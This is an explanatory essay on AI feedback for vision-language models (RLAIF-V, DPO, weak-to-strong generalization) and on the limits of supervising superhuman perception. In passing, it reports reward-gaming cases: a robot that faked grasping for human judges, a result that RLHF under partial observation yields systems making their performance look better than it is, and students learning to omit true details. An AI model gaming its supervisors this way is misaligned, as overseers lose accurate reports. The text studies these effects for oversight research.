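# What AI feedback in vision-language models implies for supervising superhuman perception

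## What does it mean to supervise a system that sees more than you do?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a room, it may write that the clock reads around 11:20, an example from *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Now suppose a different sort of image model, which Mayo Clinic built to find pancreatic cancer on routine abdominal scans, flags a scan on which specialists see a normal pancreas. Anyone who can tell the time can check the clock claim by looking at the photograph, but nobody can check the cancer claim that way, because the specialists have already looked at the scan.

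A supervisor here is the person or model that judges another model's outputs in order to train or check it. The usual training methods assume that the supervisor can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is fair for most of what vision-language models do. This assumption fails for superhuman perception, which means reliably extracting information from an image or other sensor data that the best human observers cannot extract from the same data.

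### Vision-language models and hallucination

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design, which joins two ready-made models. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A small interface converts those numbers into the form in which a language model receives words, and the language model writes the answer. A few systems have no separate encoder and learn from raw patches of the image from the start. *VisionFoundry* (2026) reports that people now use such models to answer questions about pictures, extract printed text, locate buttons on a screen and solve mathematical problems, but that the models have persistent weaknesses in basic visual perception.

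One of those weaknesses is hallucination, where the model's answer says something the image does not support. Bai and colleagues sort hallucinations by the type of error. A model may name objects that are not there (benches and a fence, in their example). It may give a real object a wrong property, such as calling blossoms pink when they are another colour. Or it may get the objects right but the relation between them wrong, such as describing people as standing around a woman and watching her when they are not. Research on hallucination mostly leaves aside omissions, which are a separate kind of error, even though a model can always hallucinate less by writing less and so leaving more out.

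### Learning from preference pairs

Comparing two answers is much easier than writing down a rule for what makes an answer good. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early method for training a system from such comparisons. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, which most people can recognise but could not specify in code. The algorithm fitted a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, to many such choices, and then trained the robot to score well on it.

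To supervise a model that writes text, a supervisor compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, forming a preference pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these pairs to train a separate reward model to predict people's choices. They then train the student, the model they want to improve, to earn high scores from the reward model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to drop the reward model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates, begins with a question: if training rewards good answers but also penalises the student for straying from where it started, what does the best possible student look like? It turns out to be the original model with the probability of each answer scaled up or down according to its reward. Turn that equation around and it gives the reward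 in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. So the student's own probabilities can do the reward model's job, and training comes down to making this quantity small for each pair:

$$
L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)
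$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including the image, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l is the other answer. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the student from before this training. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

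At the start, both fractions equal 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred answer then becomes twice as likely and the other answer half as likely, the loss with $\beta$ at 0.1 drops to about 0.63, and training keeps moving the probabilities in the same direction. A larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the frozen copy.

The supervisor's only contribution to the formula is to decide which answer gets the subscript $w$, and no term measures whether that answer is true. If the supervisor chooses wrongly, the formula moves the student toward the worse answer just as efficiently. Even a correct choice carries limited information, because it shows only which answer the supervisor thought better, and both may contain mistakes.

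### Supervisors that are models, and supervisors that are weaker

In AI feedback, a model called the labeler scores the student model's answers in place of a person, and developers turn the scores into preference pairs. If the labeler is much stronger than the student, it is easy to see why this helps, since the student in effect absorbs some of the labeler's ability. Yu and colleagues instead use labelers of comparable or equal ability to the student, and it is much less obvious that this should work.

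The wider research problem is called scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant the problem of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues meant the harder problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The first definition concerns a shortage of supervisors' time, and the second a shortage of their ability, which is the problem that superhuman perception raises. Typical proposals have models criticise each other's answers, break a problem into pieces that a person can judge, or argue opposite sides before a human or model judge. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier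 lab using such protocols in production.

Whereas scalable oversight tries to improve the supervisor, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) leaves the supervisor weak and tests whether the student can surpass it. Since nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, Burns and colleagues used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor and trained a much larger model on the small model's labels, including its errors. When the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor, they call this weak-to-strong generalization.

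Burns and colleagues argue that a strong student may outperform a weak supervisor because it has already learned a good deal about the task before it sees the supervisor's labels, so the labels need only bring out what it has learned. The student could still learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, since it is trained to match those labels. The argument therefore depends heavily on latent knowledge, meaning information that a model represents internally and may or may not report. Mediocre labels might be enough to get an image model to distinguish healthy from cancerous tissue if it already represents the difference, but they are a poor way for it to learn that difference in the first place.

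### What a supervisor can check

Long answers mix true statements with false ones, so it helps to split them into atomic claims, which are single statements of fact that a supervisor can separately judge true or false. These claims fall into three classes, based on how the supervisor can judge them.

| Class of claim | How the supervisor can settle it | A perceptual example | An inferential example |
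|---|---|---|---|
| Directly checkable | By looking at the same input as the model | The clock in this photograph reads 11:20 | The items on this bill add up to the total at the bottom |
| Indirectly checkable | By a record, an instrument, a later outcome or a proof checker | This normal-looking scan from five years ago shows early cancer, and the patient's file records what happened next | This very long proof is correct, and a proof-checking program can run through it |
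| Uncheckable | By neither route at the time the judgement is needed | This normal-looking scan from this morning shows early cancer | This million-line program does what the user intended |

The proof example is now real. Anthropic has published a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude wrote in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The million lines of code are Burns and colleagues' example of work too complicated for people to supervise reliably. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises another inferential case, an "alien science" in which AI systems come up with research ideas that people can no longer verify.

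Other researchers make a similar distinction, though usually between whole tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues distinguish problems that can be graded by their outcomes from those that cannot.

The two scans in the table might be the same scan. A researcher can train and test a cancer detector on archived scans because the files contain the diagnoses. A doctor with a new patient has no such file, and by the time the outcome is known it may be too late to act on it. The class of a claim therefore depends on who is judging it, with what tools, and when. Even the clock claim is uncheckable for a judge who has a written description of the photograph but cannot see it.

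Supervision also depends on what the supervisor is expert in, and even partial expertise can help measure a model's accuracy. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can say with confidence that it is not a heart condition. Suppose each question on a test has four possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty. For every question, researchers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask only whether the correct answer belongs to her specialty. When she says no, they record whether the model avoided her option. A model that avoided it may still be wrong, since two of the three remaining options are also incorrect, but researchers can correct for this because they chose the specialist at random. If the model avoids the excluded option 90% of the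 time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

This method needs more data because, at that accuracy, it takes nearly four exclusions to match the statistical precision of one full answer. It also needs a reliable specialist for every option, and it doesn't make any single diagnosis checkable. Researchers can still use it to measure how often a model is right, even though in most cases they can't tell whether a particular answer was correct.

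### How supervisors fall short

A supervisor who cannot check a claim may lack the input, may have the input but be unable to make out the detail, or may see the detail but be unable to draw the inference. These problems are easy to confuse, and they need different remedies.

The information a supervisor lacks can be as ordinary as depth. In 2017 work at OpenAI, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the video could not tell how far away things were, and the training rewarded what looked right to them. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth.

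*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that when people judge from partial observations, RLHF is guaranteed under certain conditions to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, goes out of its way to make a good impression, or both. It sometimes helps if the training method correctly accounts for what the person could not see, but in some realistic cases the feedback still leaves it ambiguous what the person wanted.

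A supervisor can have the input and still not see what is in it, as happens with medical scans. A pixel in a computed tomography (CT) image can take 4,096 levels of gray, according to *Pixel-Level Deep Segmentation*, while radiologists' displays support at most 256. Published estimates of how many grays a person can tell apart range from about 30 to about 870, according to *Seeing or believing in hyperplexed spatial proteomics via antibodies*. Even the highest estimate is far below 4,096.

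Radiologists cope by choosing a window, a band of values that the screen stretches from black to white. Values below the band appear black, and those above it appear white. In *Human visual perception‐based grayscale contrast enhancement with adaptive window settings*, Zhou and Tian (2025) show that with a standard body window 300 units wide, a spot that differs from its surroundings by 3 units differs by about 2.5 gray levels on the screen. In the model of vision they use, the smallest difference an eye notices is 3 levels against mid-gray and 20 against black. A careful reader could therefore miss the spot even though it is on the screen, whereas a narrower window would make it stand out.

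Some of what software extracts from a scan can't be made visible by adjusting the display window. *Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer* describes texture measurements that the human eye cannot discern, such as how often two particular brightness values occur in a given spatial relationship. A program could print the measurement next to the image, but the radiologist would not know what it implied about the pancreas. Better instruments can give radiologists details they could not see, which is some progress, but radiologists still can't check the software's claim if they don't know how to draw the inference from those details.

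A supervisor can see everything a system sees and still fail to draw the right conclusions from it. A person can read every character of a million-line program, for example, and still not know what it does. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on gaps in both information and reasoning. In some tasks, the judge could not read an article that the other models could. In others, the judge had all the same material but was a weaker reasoner. The paper criticizes earlier work for relying too heavily on withheld articles, since the long-run gap between people and superhuman systems will probably include reasoning and knowledge as well. This criticism seems right, because hiding an article is convenient for experimenters, but a judge who lacks only the article could settle the question by reading it.

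Describing a photograph seems to be one of the easiest tasks to supervise. The supervisor has the picture, most of the objects are large enough to see, and checking whether there is a fence takes no chain of reasoning. It is therefore an open question whether AI feedback improves image descriptions mainly because they are unusually easy to supervise.

Even if the ease of checking explains all of the success with photographs, that would not tell us whether the lessons carry over to claims that the supervisor cannot check, like the one about this morning's scan. Training a student only on checkable claims might make it more accurate in everything it reports, or only in the claims that somebody can check.

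## What did AI feedback achieve in vision-language models, and how weak were the supervisors?

RLAIF-V (Yu et al., 2024, revised 2025) trains vision-language models to hallucinate less, using only freely available models as labelers. Yu and colleagues ran it in two set-ups. In the first, the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT labeled answers from the student, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5. In the second, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM judged its own answers, so no stronger model supervised it.

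Earlier AI feedback for vision-language models mostly came from expensive commercial systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4V, which were stronger than the models they judged. RLAIF-V tries to do without a stronger model.

### From a photograph to a preference pair

The student first answers the same prompt about the same image several times, with only the random seed changed. In preference training, the student learns from any difference between the two answers in a pair, including style and word choice. Answers from one model under the same settings tend to share a style, so the student learns mostly from differences in what they claim.

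A small text-only language model then splits each answer into atomic claims, leaves out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The labeler gets the image and the question, and Yu and colleagues record how probable it makes the answer "yes" and how probable it makes "no". If "no" is more probable, the claim counts as rejected. The score of the whole answer is

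$$
S = -\,n_{\mathrm{rej}}
$$

where $n_{\mathrm{rej}}$ is the number of rejected claims.

Suppose the image shows a kitchen and the student has written three answers, each with three claims. The probabilities here are made up.

| Answer | Claim | Yes | No | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A woman is standing at the counter | 0.97 | 0.03 | |
| A | There is a kettle on the stove | 0.88 | 0.12 | |
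| A | The clock reads around 11:20 | 0.62 | 0.38 | |
| B | A woman is standing at the counter | 0.97 | 0.03 | |
| B | There are two mugs on the shelf | 0.47 | 0.53 | Yes |
| B | The clock reads around 11:20 | 0.62 | 0.38 | |
| C | A woman is standing at the counter | 0.97 | 0.03 | |
| C | A dog is lying under the table | 0.04 | 0.96 | Yes |
| C | The clock reads around 3:40 | 0.21 | 0.79 | Yes |

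Answer A scores 0, B scores −1 and C scores −2. Any two answers with different scores can form a preference pair, which gives three candidates (A over B, A over C, and B over C). Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt, picked at random, to save computing time. They train the student on these pairs with direct preference optimization, then have the updated student answer a new batch of prompts and repeat the process. The repetition matters because the student's mistakes change as it learns. In an experiment with the 12B model, training on one fixed batch soon stopped helping, while repeated rounds kept reducing the number of invented objects.

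The scoring rule ignores both the labeler's confidence and the correct details in an answer. It deducts one point for the dog, which the labeler is nearly certain is absent, and one point for the mugs, about which the labeler is almost undecided. If the mugs are on the shelf but the labeler can't make them out, answer B still loses a point, and the student learns to omit such details. A fourth answer that mentioned only the woman would score 0, the same as answer A, because the rule gives no credit for mentioning the kettle.

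Yu and colleagues guard against the most obvious consequence, that the student learns to write very short answers. They drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until preferred and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average. The student can still name fewer things in the same number of words.

### The students against their labelers

Object HalBench, the narrowest test, counts how many of a model's detailed image descriptions mention a common object that isn't in the image. In a broader test, human annotators checked 146 answers, a mix of long descriptions and replies to short questions, and marked every answer that contained a hallucination. AMBER includes image descriptions and yes/no questions, and the accuracy figures below come from the yes/no questions. MMStar measures general ability with 1,500 difficult multiple-choice questions.

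The last two rows of the table come from a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built. GPT-4 compares a model's answer with GPT-4V's, using a long written description of the image as its reference. It decides which answer contains fewer hallucinations and which is better overall. GPT-4V scores 50 by definition.

| Measure (%) | 7B student before | 7B student after | 34B labeler | 12B model before | 12B model after its own feedback | GPT-4V |
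|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented objects (lower is better) | 54.5 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 19.4 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| Answers with a hallucination, rated by people (lower is better) | 67.1 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 52.7 | 35.6 | 45.9 |
| AMBER accuracy | 73.5 | 76.8 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.4 |
| MMStar | 33.3 | 35.4 | 51.6 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| Wins on trustworthiness | 36.9 | 47.2 | 44.4 | 44.7 | 58.1 | 50.0 |
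| Wins overall | 16.2 | 22.5 | 35.4 | 18.5 | 28.3 | 50.0 |

The 7B student went from inventing objects in more than half of its descriptions to doing so in about a tenth, slightly less often than the model that taught it. The 12B model cut its rate by about three quarters without an outside judge.

Answers with invented objects fell by 81% for the 7B student, but on the broader human test, answers with any hallucination fell by only 34%, from 98 to 65 of the 146. Most of the remaining errors were presumably wrong colours, counts, positions and the like. The student hallucinated in 65 answers and its labeler in 78, but with a sample this small, a gap of 13 could easily be luck. The student's own improvement is much less likely to be luck.

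The student stayed behind its labeler on the other measures. Its AMBER accuracy rose by about 3 points but ended nearly 5 points short of the labeler's. On MMStar it gained 2 points against a gap of 18. In the last two rows of the table, GPT-4 judged the student more trustworthy than its labeler but much less useful. The 12B model likewise beats GPT-4V on every hallucination measure in the table but loses badly to it on overall wins. Training made the 7B student more careful about what it asserted, but the student still saw and understood far less than its labeler.

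Yu and colleagues then reduced hallucinations further without more training. For each question, they sampled 32 answers from the 7B model or 16 from the 12B model, scored each answer by how much more probable the earlier training had made it, averaged over its words, and kept the highest-scoring one. Without the averaging, the score favors short answers. The human-rated hallucination rate fell again, from 44.5% to 39.7% for the 7B model and from 35.6% to 29.5% for the 12B.

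### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Splitting answers into claims made the biggest difference. Yu and colleagues trained the 7B student on several kinds of feedback and asked people whether they agreed with the preference pairs. These runs had higher hallucination rates than the main result, so they are best compared with each other.

| Feedback | Human agreement with the pairs | Answers with invented objects after training |
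|---|---|---|
| 34B labeler, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| 34B labeler, whole answers at once | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| 12B labeler, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Existing dataset of GPT-4V's judgements | 92.3% | 37.9% |

When the 34B model had to grade whole answers, training on its verdicts barely improved the student, which started at 54.5%. The same model, given the same image, supervised well once each question was small enough. I would not rely on the GPT-4V row, which appears to show open models beating a stronger commercial one, because its dataset came from another project and differs in more than the labeler.

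The 96.7% figure also needs care because it counts ties as agreement. An earlier version of the paper reported a pairwise accuracy of 70.0% for the same scoring method. If ties account for the whole difference, people judged the two answers equally good in about a quarter of the pairs and thought the method had ranked only about 3% in the wrong order. On the same assumption, they thought whole-answer grading had ranked a third in the wrong order.

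The earlier version also tested three labelers on the 7B student, including the student itself. When the labelers judged answers claim by claim, the student's rate of answers with invented objects fell to 39.5% with its own feedback, 33.0% with the 12B model's and 20.6% with the 34B model's. Self-supervision therefore worked for the small model too, but a better labeler worked much better. When the labelers graded whole answers, the rates were 48.4%, 46.7% and 58.4% in the same order, so larger labelers were not consistently better, and the 34B model's feedback left the student worse than it started.

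The method of combining verdicts mattered nearly as much as the method of getting them. Yu and colleagues compared scoring descriptions by the number of rejected claims with scoring them by the percentage rejected. With counting, 13.3% of descriptions still contained invented objects, compared with 27.1% with percentages. One plausible reason is that a student scored by percentage can offset an invention by adding safe, true remarks. Counting prevents this, but a student can then avoid rejections by making few claims.

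The other large effect came from having the student write both answers in each pair. Yu and colleagues took an existing set of prompts for which people had corrected models' hallucinations by hand. After training on those corrections, the student invented objects in 28.5% of its descriptions, compared with 10.1% for RLAIF-V on the same prompts. They then replaced the preferred answers in RLAIF-V's data with the human-written text. This made the preferred answers more accurate, but the rate rose to 25.7%. They guess that the student learned superficial differences between human and machine writing.

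The human-corrected dataset contains no answers by LLaVA 1.5. People carefully corrected other models' mistakes, so we can't conclude that the AI labeler judged images better than they did. More than two thirds of the answers come from two models, and when Yu and colleagues scored models on eight types of question, those two models' strengths and weaknesses had almost no correlation with LLaVA 1.5's (−0.08 and −0.09).

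The paper breaks down hallucinations by those eight types, which include attributes, counting and spatial relations, only for models before training, so the breakdown doesn't show which types the training removed. The closest substitute is a breakdown by the skill each question requires. On the 261 test questions, the 7B student's trustworthiness win rate rose from 50.0% to 59.8% for fine visual detail and from 31.0% to 46.0% for overall impressions of a scene. It rose only from 36.8% to 39.5% for relations between things in the picture, and fell from 42.2% to 35.9% for inferences about attributes, such as what an object is for.

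The 12B model doesn't show the same apparent pattern of feedback helping with perception and failing with inference. Its largest gain outside the two smallest categories was on relations, from 35.5% to 56.6%, and it got slightly worse on overall impressions and on reading text. Most categories have between 28 and 61 questions, so a change of a few points may be due to chance. We can't tell from these figures whether AI feedback works better for perception than for inference.

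### Later tests

LLaVA 1.5 hallucinated so much that almost any sensible feedback might have helped it. Within months, *MiniCPM-V* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provided a harder test. The researchers used RLAIF-V, with the same 34B labeler, as the last stage of training for an 8-billion-parameter model designed to run on phones. They sampled ten answers per prompt and trained on only 6,000 preference pairs.

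This student was about as good as its labeler from the start. Before the feedback, it averaged 64.5 on OpenCompass, a collection of 11 benchmarks, against the labeler's 62.7. It invented objects in 13.1% of its descriptions, compared with the 12.6% Yu and colleagues had measured for the labeler. After the feedback, the student's rate fell to 10.3% and its OpenCompass average rose to 65.1. LLaVA 1.5's rate had also fallen, but by 44 points rather than about 3. Although the labeler had the lower OpenCompass average, it was still ahead on several of the individual benchmarks, including one of real-world spatial understanding, while the student led by a wide margin on visual mathematics.

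*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026), the most probing test of RLAIF-V, measured what the public 7B model left out as well as what it made up. On 500 photographs, 3.4% of the objects it mentioned were false, compared with 14.4% for LLaVA 1.5 without RLAIF-V training. But its captions also mentioned fewer of the objects actually present, 68.4% instead of 80.5%. They named 2.2 kinds of object on average instead of 3.2, even though they were slightly longer, at 93 words instead of 90. The length filter does not prevent this kind of omission.

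Lee then measured how much of the improvement the untrained model could achieve just by ending its captions earlier. At each step of writing, a model assigns some probability to stopping. Lee raised that probability in the untrained model until its captions mentioned as few of the real objects as RLAIF-V's did. Captions tend to get less reliable as they go on, so stopping early removes a larger share of the false mentions than of the true ones. The untrained model's error rate fell to about 7.7%, a drop equal to 61% of the improvement from RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V's error rate was a further 4.3 percentage points lower, which saying less does not explain.

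The share was 58% on a second set of 500 photographs but only 20% on AMBER's image descriptions, because the trained model had lost very little coverage there. Lee does not claim that the training simply taught the model to stop early, and the long captions contradict that explanation. When Lee pushed the trained model to keep writing, it mostly repeated objects it had already named and recovered just 2% of the lost coverage on the first set of photographs. Yet the untrained model's caption of the same image named 47% of the kinds of object that the trained model missed, so the model could evidently identify many of these objects before the feedback but stopped mentioning them afterwards.

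Results were similar on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. The trained model was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the untrained one. Lee could reproduce the trained model's accuracy to within a point by adjusting how readily the untrained model answered yes to match the trained model. This is consistent with the gain that Yu and colleagues found on AMBER's questions, since a change in how readily a model answers yes can help on one set of questions and hurt on another.

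RLAIF-V still performed best of the four trained versions of LLaVA 1.5 that Lee studied. It kept the largest gain at equal coverage and was the only one with a large, image-dependent preference for real objects. CSR, a rival method in which the model also scores its own answers, did worse, since early stopping reproduced 86% of its improvement on the first set of photographs and all of it on AMBER.

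AI feedback from a labeler of similar ability does make image descriptions more accurate, though by less than the headline figures suggest, and it also makes models leave out some things that are really in the image. Lee's measurement is better, but it is of an old model, and *MiniCPM-V* dates from 2024. Neither shows how much the same feedback would help the far stronger vision-language models of 2026.

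### How weak the supervisors were

The 7B student learned from a stronger model, although Yu and colleagues describe their labelers as peers of "comparable or equal capabilities". Its 34B labeler was nearly five times its size, invented objects less than a quarter as often, and scored far higher on MMStar. Even the 12B model, the "smaller labeler" in the ablation, was much more reliable than the student. The student eventually did slightly better than the 34B labeler on one measure, hallucination, but the labeler was the stronger model when training began.

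The better evidence comes from the 12B model that judged itself and the 7B model in the earlier version of the paper. Both had help from an 8B version of Llama 3, which split answers into claims and had been trained to do so on examples from a 70B version. The 8B model contributed language skill but no information about the pictures, so the students made all the visual judgements themselves. *MiniCPM-V* adds a case in which the labeler and student were roughly equal overall but had different strengths.

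| Student | Labeler | How the labeler compared at the start | Fall in answers with invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | Much stronger | 54.5% to 10.5% |
| OmniLMM, 12B | Itself | Equal | 19.4% to 4.5% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, 8B | LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | About level | 13.1% to 10.3% |

Unlike Burns and colleagues' work on weak-to-strong generalization, none of these experiments used a labeler that was clearly weaker than the student in every respect. They are therefore evidence about supervision between models of similar ability.

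The students in these experiments were far from superhuman perception. The training images were photographs, film stills, landmarks and pictures containing text, and the students saw less in them than an ordinary person would. We know the feedback was good because people could look at the same images, say whether they agreed with the labeler's choices, and count the hallucinations afterwards. If a scan looked normal to every specialist, the labeler might reject a true finding, just as it might reject a correct mention of two faint mugs on a shelf, and no annotator could catch the mistake by looking.

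The self-supervised 12B model must have been better at checking its claims than at making them, which is a narrower and rather odd finding. Its labeler had the same image, training and visual ability as the student, so the feedback cannot have given the student any information about the pictures that it couldn't already work out.

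## Why can a labeler no better than the student still improve it?

A model's verification gap is the difference between how well it checks a given answer and how well it produces one. People have such gaps too. For example, many could pick a face out of a line-up that they couldn't describe to a police artist. For image descriptions, the gap seems real but uneven, and it only partly explains why the feedback works.

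### Checking a named object is easier than describing a scene

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, measured the gap directly. They had LLaVA 1.5, the 7B model that Yu and colleagues used as a student, describe 500 photographs, and they picked out the objects it had invented. They then asked it about each one, with questions like "Is there a clock in the image?", and deleted the object whenever it answered no. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%. Invented objects fell from 14.3% of all objects mentioned to 9.3%, which means that the model rejected a little under 40% of its own inventions. (Out of 100 mentions, 14.3 are false. Deleting 5.5 of them leaves 8.8 out of 94.5, or 9.3%.)

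Their explanation is that each word of a free description depends on the words before it. A description that has already mentioned a sofa and a television tends to mention a potted plant next, because descriptions of living rooms usually do. The answer to a direct question about the plant is less influenced by such earlier words. This is plausible, though the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations.

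Chen and colleagues asked only about objects that weren't there, so a model that answered no to everything would have scored perfectly. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*. They checked by hand 100 of LLaVA 1.5's yes/no answers about claims from its own descriptions. When the claim was that an object existed, "no" was right 94% of the time and "yes" 97%. For attributes such as colour, the figures were 80% and 82%, and for relations between objects 77% and 74%. The sample is small, but the model clearly wasn't just saying no. It was also much better at judging whether an object was there than how objects were related.

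### Small questions are easier than whole answers

Yu and colleagues' 34B labeler supervised well when it judged individual claims and badly when it graded whole answers. To grade a whole answer, a labeler has to find every claim, check each against the picture and weigh the mistakes, all in one judgment.

Even one sentence may be too much to judge at once. In OSCAR, Chen and colleagues' training method, the model reads one sentence of its own description and judges whether it mentions any object missing from the image. Training on that signal alone reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects only from 49.0% to 46.7%. Asking about one named object at a time had brought it down to 36.0%. These results aren't strictly comparable, because the 36.0% came from editing descriptions, not training, and the experimenters already knew which objects to ask about. Still, the difference is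 in the direction one would expect if single objects are easier to judge.

Breaking a problem into more questions doesn't always help. In *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a 3B model, Qwen2.5-VL, wrote its own checking questions, answered them, and then decided whether to keep its original answer. On a benchmark of everyday photographs, final accuracy was 51.7% with one checking question, 50.6% with two and 50.2% with three. Accuracy also fell as questions were added on the science and table benchmarks. The wording of the check mattered more than the number of questions. On the photographs, accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% across five fixed instructions that all asked for a yes or no, and no wording was best on all three benchmarks.

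Each extra question the model generates may be irrelevant, or the model may answer it wrongly. RLAIF-V avoids some of this risk because its questions only restate claims the student has already made.

### Choosing among answers the student already gives

The labeler in these methods only chooses among answers the student has written, so it depends on the student being right some of the time. If every description the student writes of a kitchen includes a dog that isn't there, the labeler may reject the dog every time, but all the scores drop by the same amount, so no pair of descriptions teaches the student to leave it out.

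The student needs each pair of answers to be ranked correctly, but neither answer has to be good. The clearest evidence comes from text-only language models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took a model that put an average of 5.9 bold headings in its answers and tried to make it use more. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1. Reversing the preference cut it to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

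General ability also improves, but less. An 8B model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 after it was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. Reversing the preference lowered the score to 63.2, and training the model only to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. In a simplified mathematical setting, Geng and colleagues prove that the difference between two weak teachers can point a student in the right direction even if each teacher alone would mislead it.

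The 81 headings also show a risk of preference training, which pushes a model in a direction without setting a limit. The student had begun to turn nearly every word into a heading. A student that learns to prefer answers with fewer rejected claims could overshoot too, which would fit Lee's finding that RLAIF-V's student stopped mentioning many objects that were present.

### Why a better teacher can make things worse

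Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 to copy descriptions from Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger and much newer model, and this made LLaVA hallucinate more. On POPE, which asks yes/no questions about objects, LLaVA scored below its starting point and got worse as they added training examples, even though Qwen3-VL-8B did better than LLaVA on that test.

They also compared sources of training text, training by plain imitation on 10,000 examples from each. The figures are for AMBER's image descriptions.

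| Descriptions the student imitated | Share of mentioned objects that are invented | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL's | 9.2% | 62.7% |
| Its own, unselected | 7.5% | 30.6% |
| Its own, selected by OSCAR | 4.5% | 15.4% |

Some of the jump to 62.7% may just reflect longer, more detailed descriptions, which leave more room for error. But the share of mentions that were false also rose. Chen and colleagues argue that the teacher describes small or obscure things that the student can't see, such as a mouse beside a laptop. The student can't learn to see the mouse from the sentence, so it learns that descriptions contain such details and invents some.

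Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, had already found something similar. They tested small vision-language models on the contents of detailed human-written captions, then had a language model remove whatever each small model got wrong more than 20% of the time. Human raters judged 33.4% of a 7B LLaVA model's claims false when it was trained on the full captions, and 17.1% when it was trained on the edited ones. Training on the edited captions also led the model to write about half as many words and cover less of each picture. Shorter training captions alone don't explain the result, since cutting sentences without regard to what the model knew gave a worse balance of accuracy and detail.

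A weak labeler that picks among the student's own answers avoids this problem because the student could already give each of those answers.

### How much of the gain comes from self-checking

OSCAR used both self-checking and the dataset's object labels to select the descriptions in the last row of the table. It builds a description one sentence at a time, trying several continuations and scoring each with the model's own check. It then gives the completed description a second score, which is zero if the description mentions any object missing from the dataset's list of what the photograph contains. Otherwise, the model rates the description's logic and fluency. OSCAR makes preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring descriptions and trains the student on them.

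After three rounds, the share of descriptions with invented objects had fallen from 49.0% to 27.6%. When the parts were tested separately after one round, the share was 45.6% with the search and the model's own sentence check but no object lists, 44.0% with the search and the lists but no check, and 32.0% with all three. The model's check therefore added a good deal to the true lists but did little without them.

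Han and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they used no true lists. LLaVA 1.5 wrote three answers to each prompt and then acted as its own labeler. As in RLAIF-V, they ranked the answers by the number of rejected claims. GPT-4 extracted some of the claims, but only from text. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, though the baseline was 29.4% in their tests of separate components. The descriptions still covered 50.2% of the objects AMBER looks for, about one point less than before.

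The gain depended on how reliable the checks were. The hallucination rate fell to 12.5% when Han and colleagues trained only on claims about whether objects exist. It was 15.2% when they added claims from the same descriptions about attributes and relations, which the model judged less accurately. The gain also depended on letting the student say less. When they required the preferred answer to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one, the rate fell only to 25.9%, although that rule also discarded about half the training pairs.

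Newer models gained much less. The same method took Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 26.6% to only 25.2% on AMBER.

### What happens when the labeler cannot see the error

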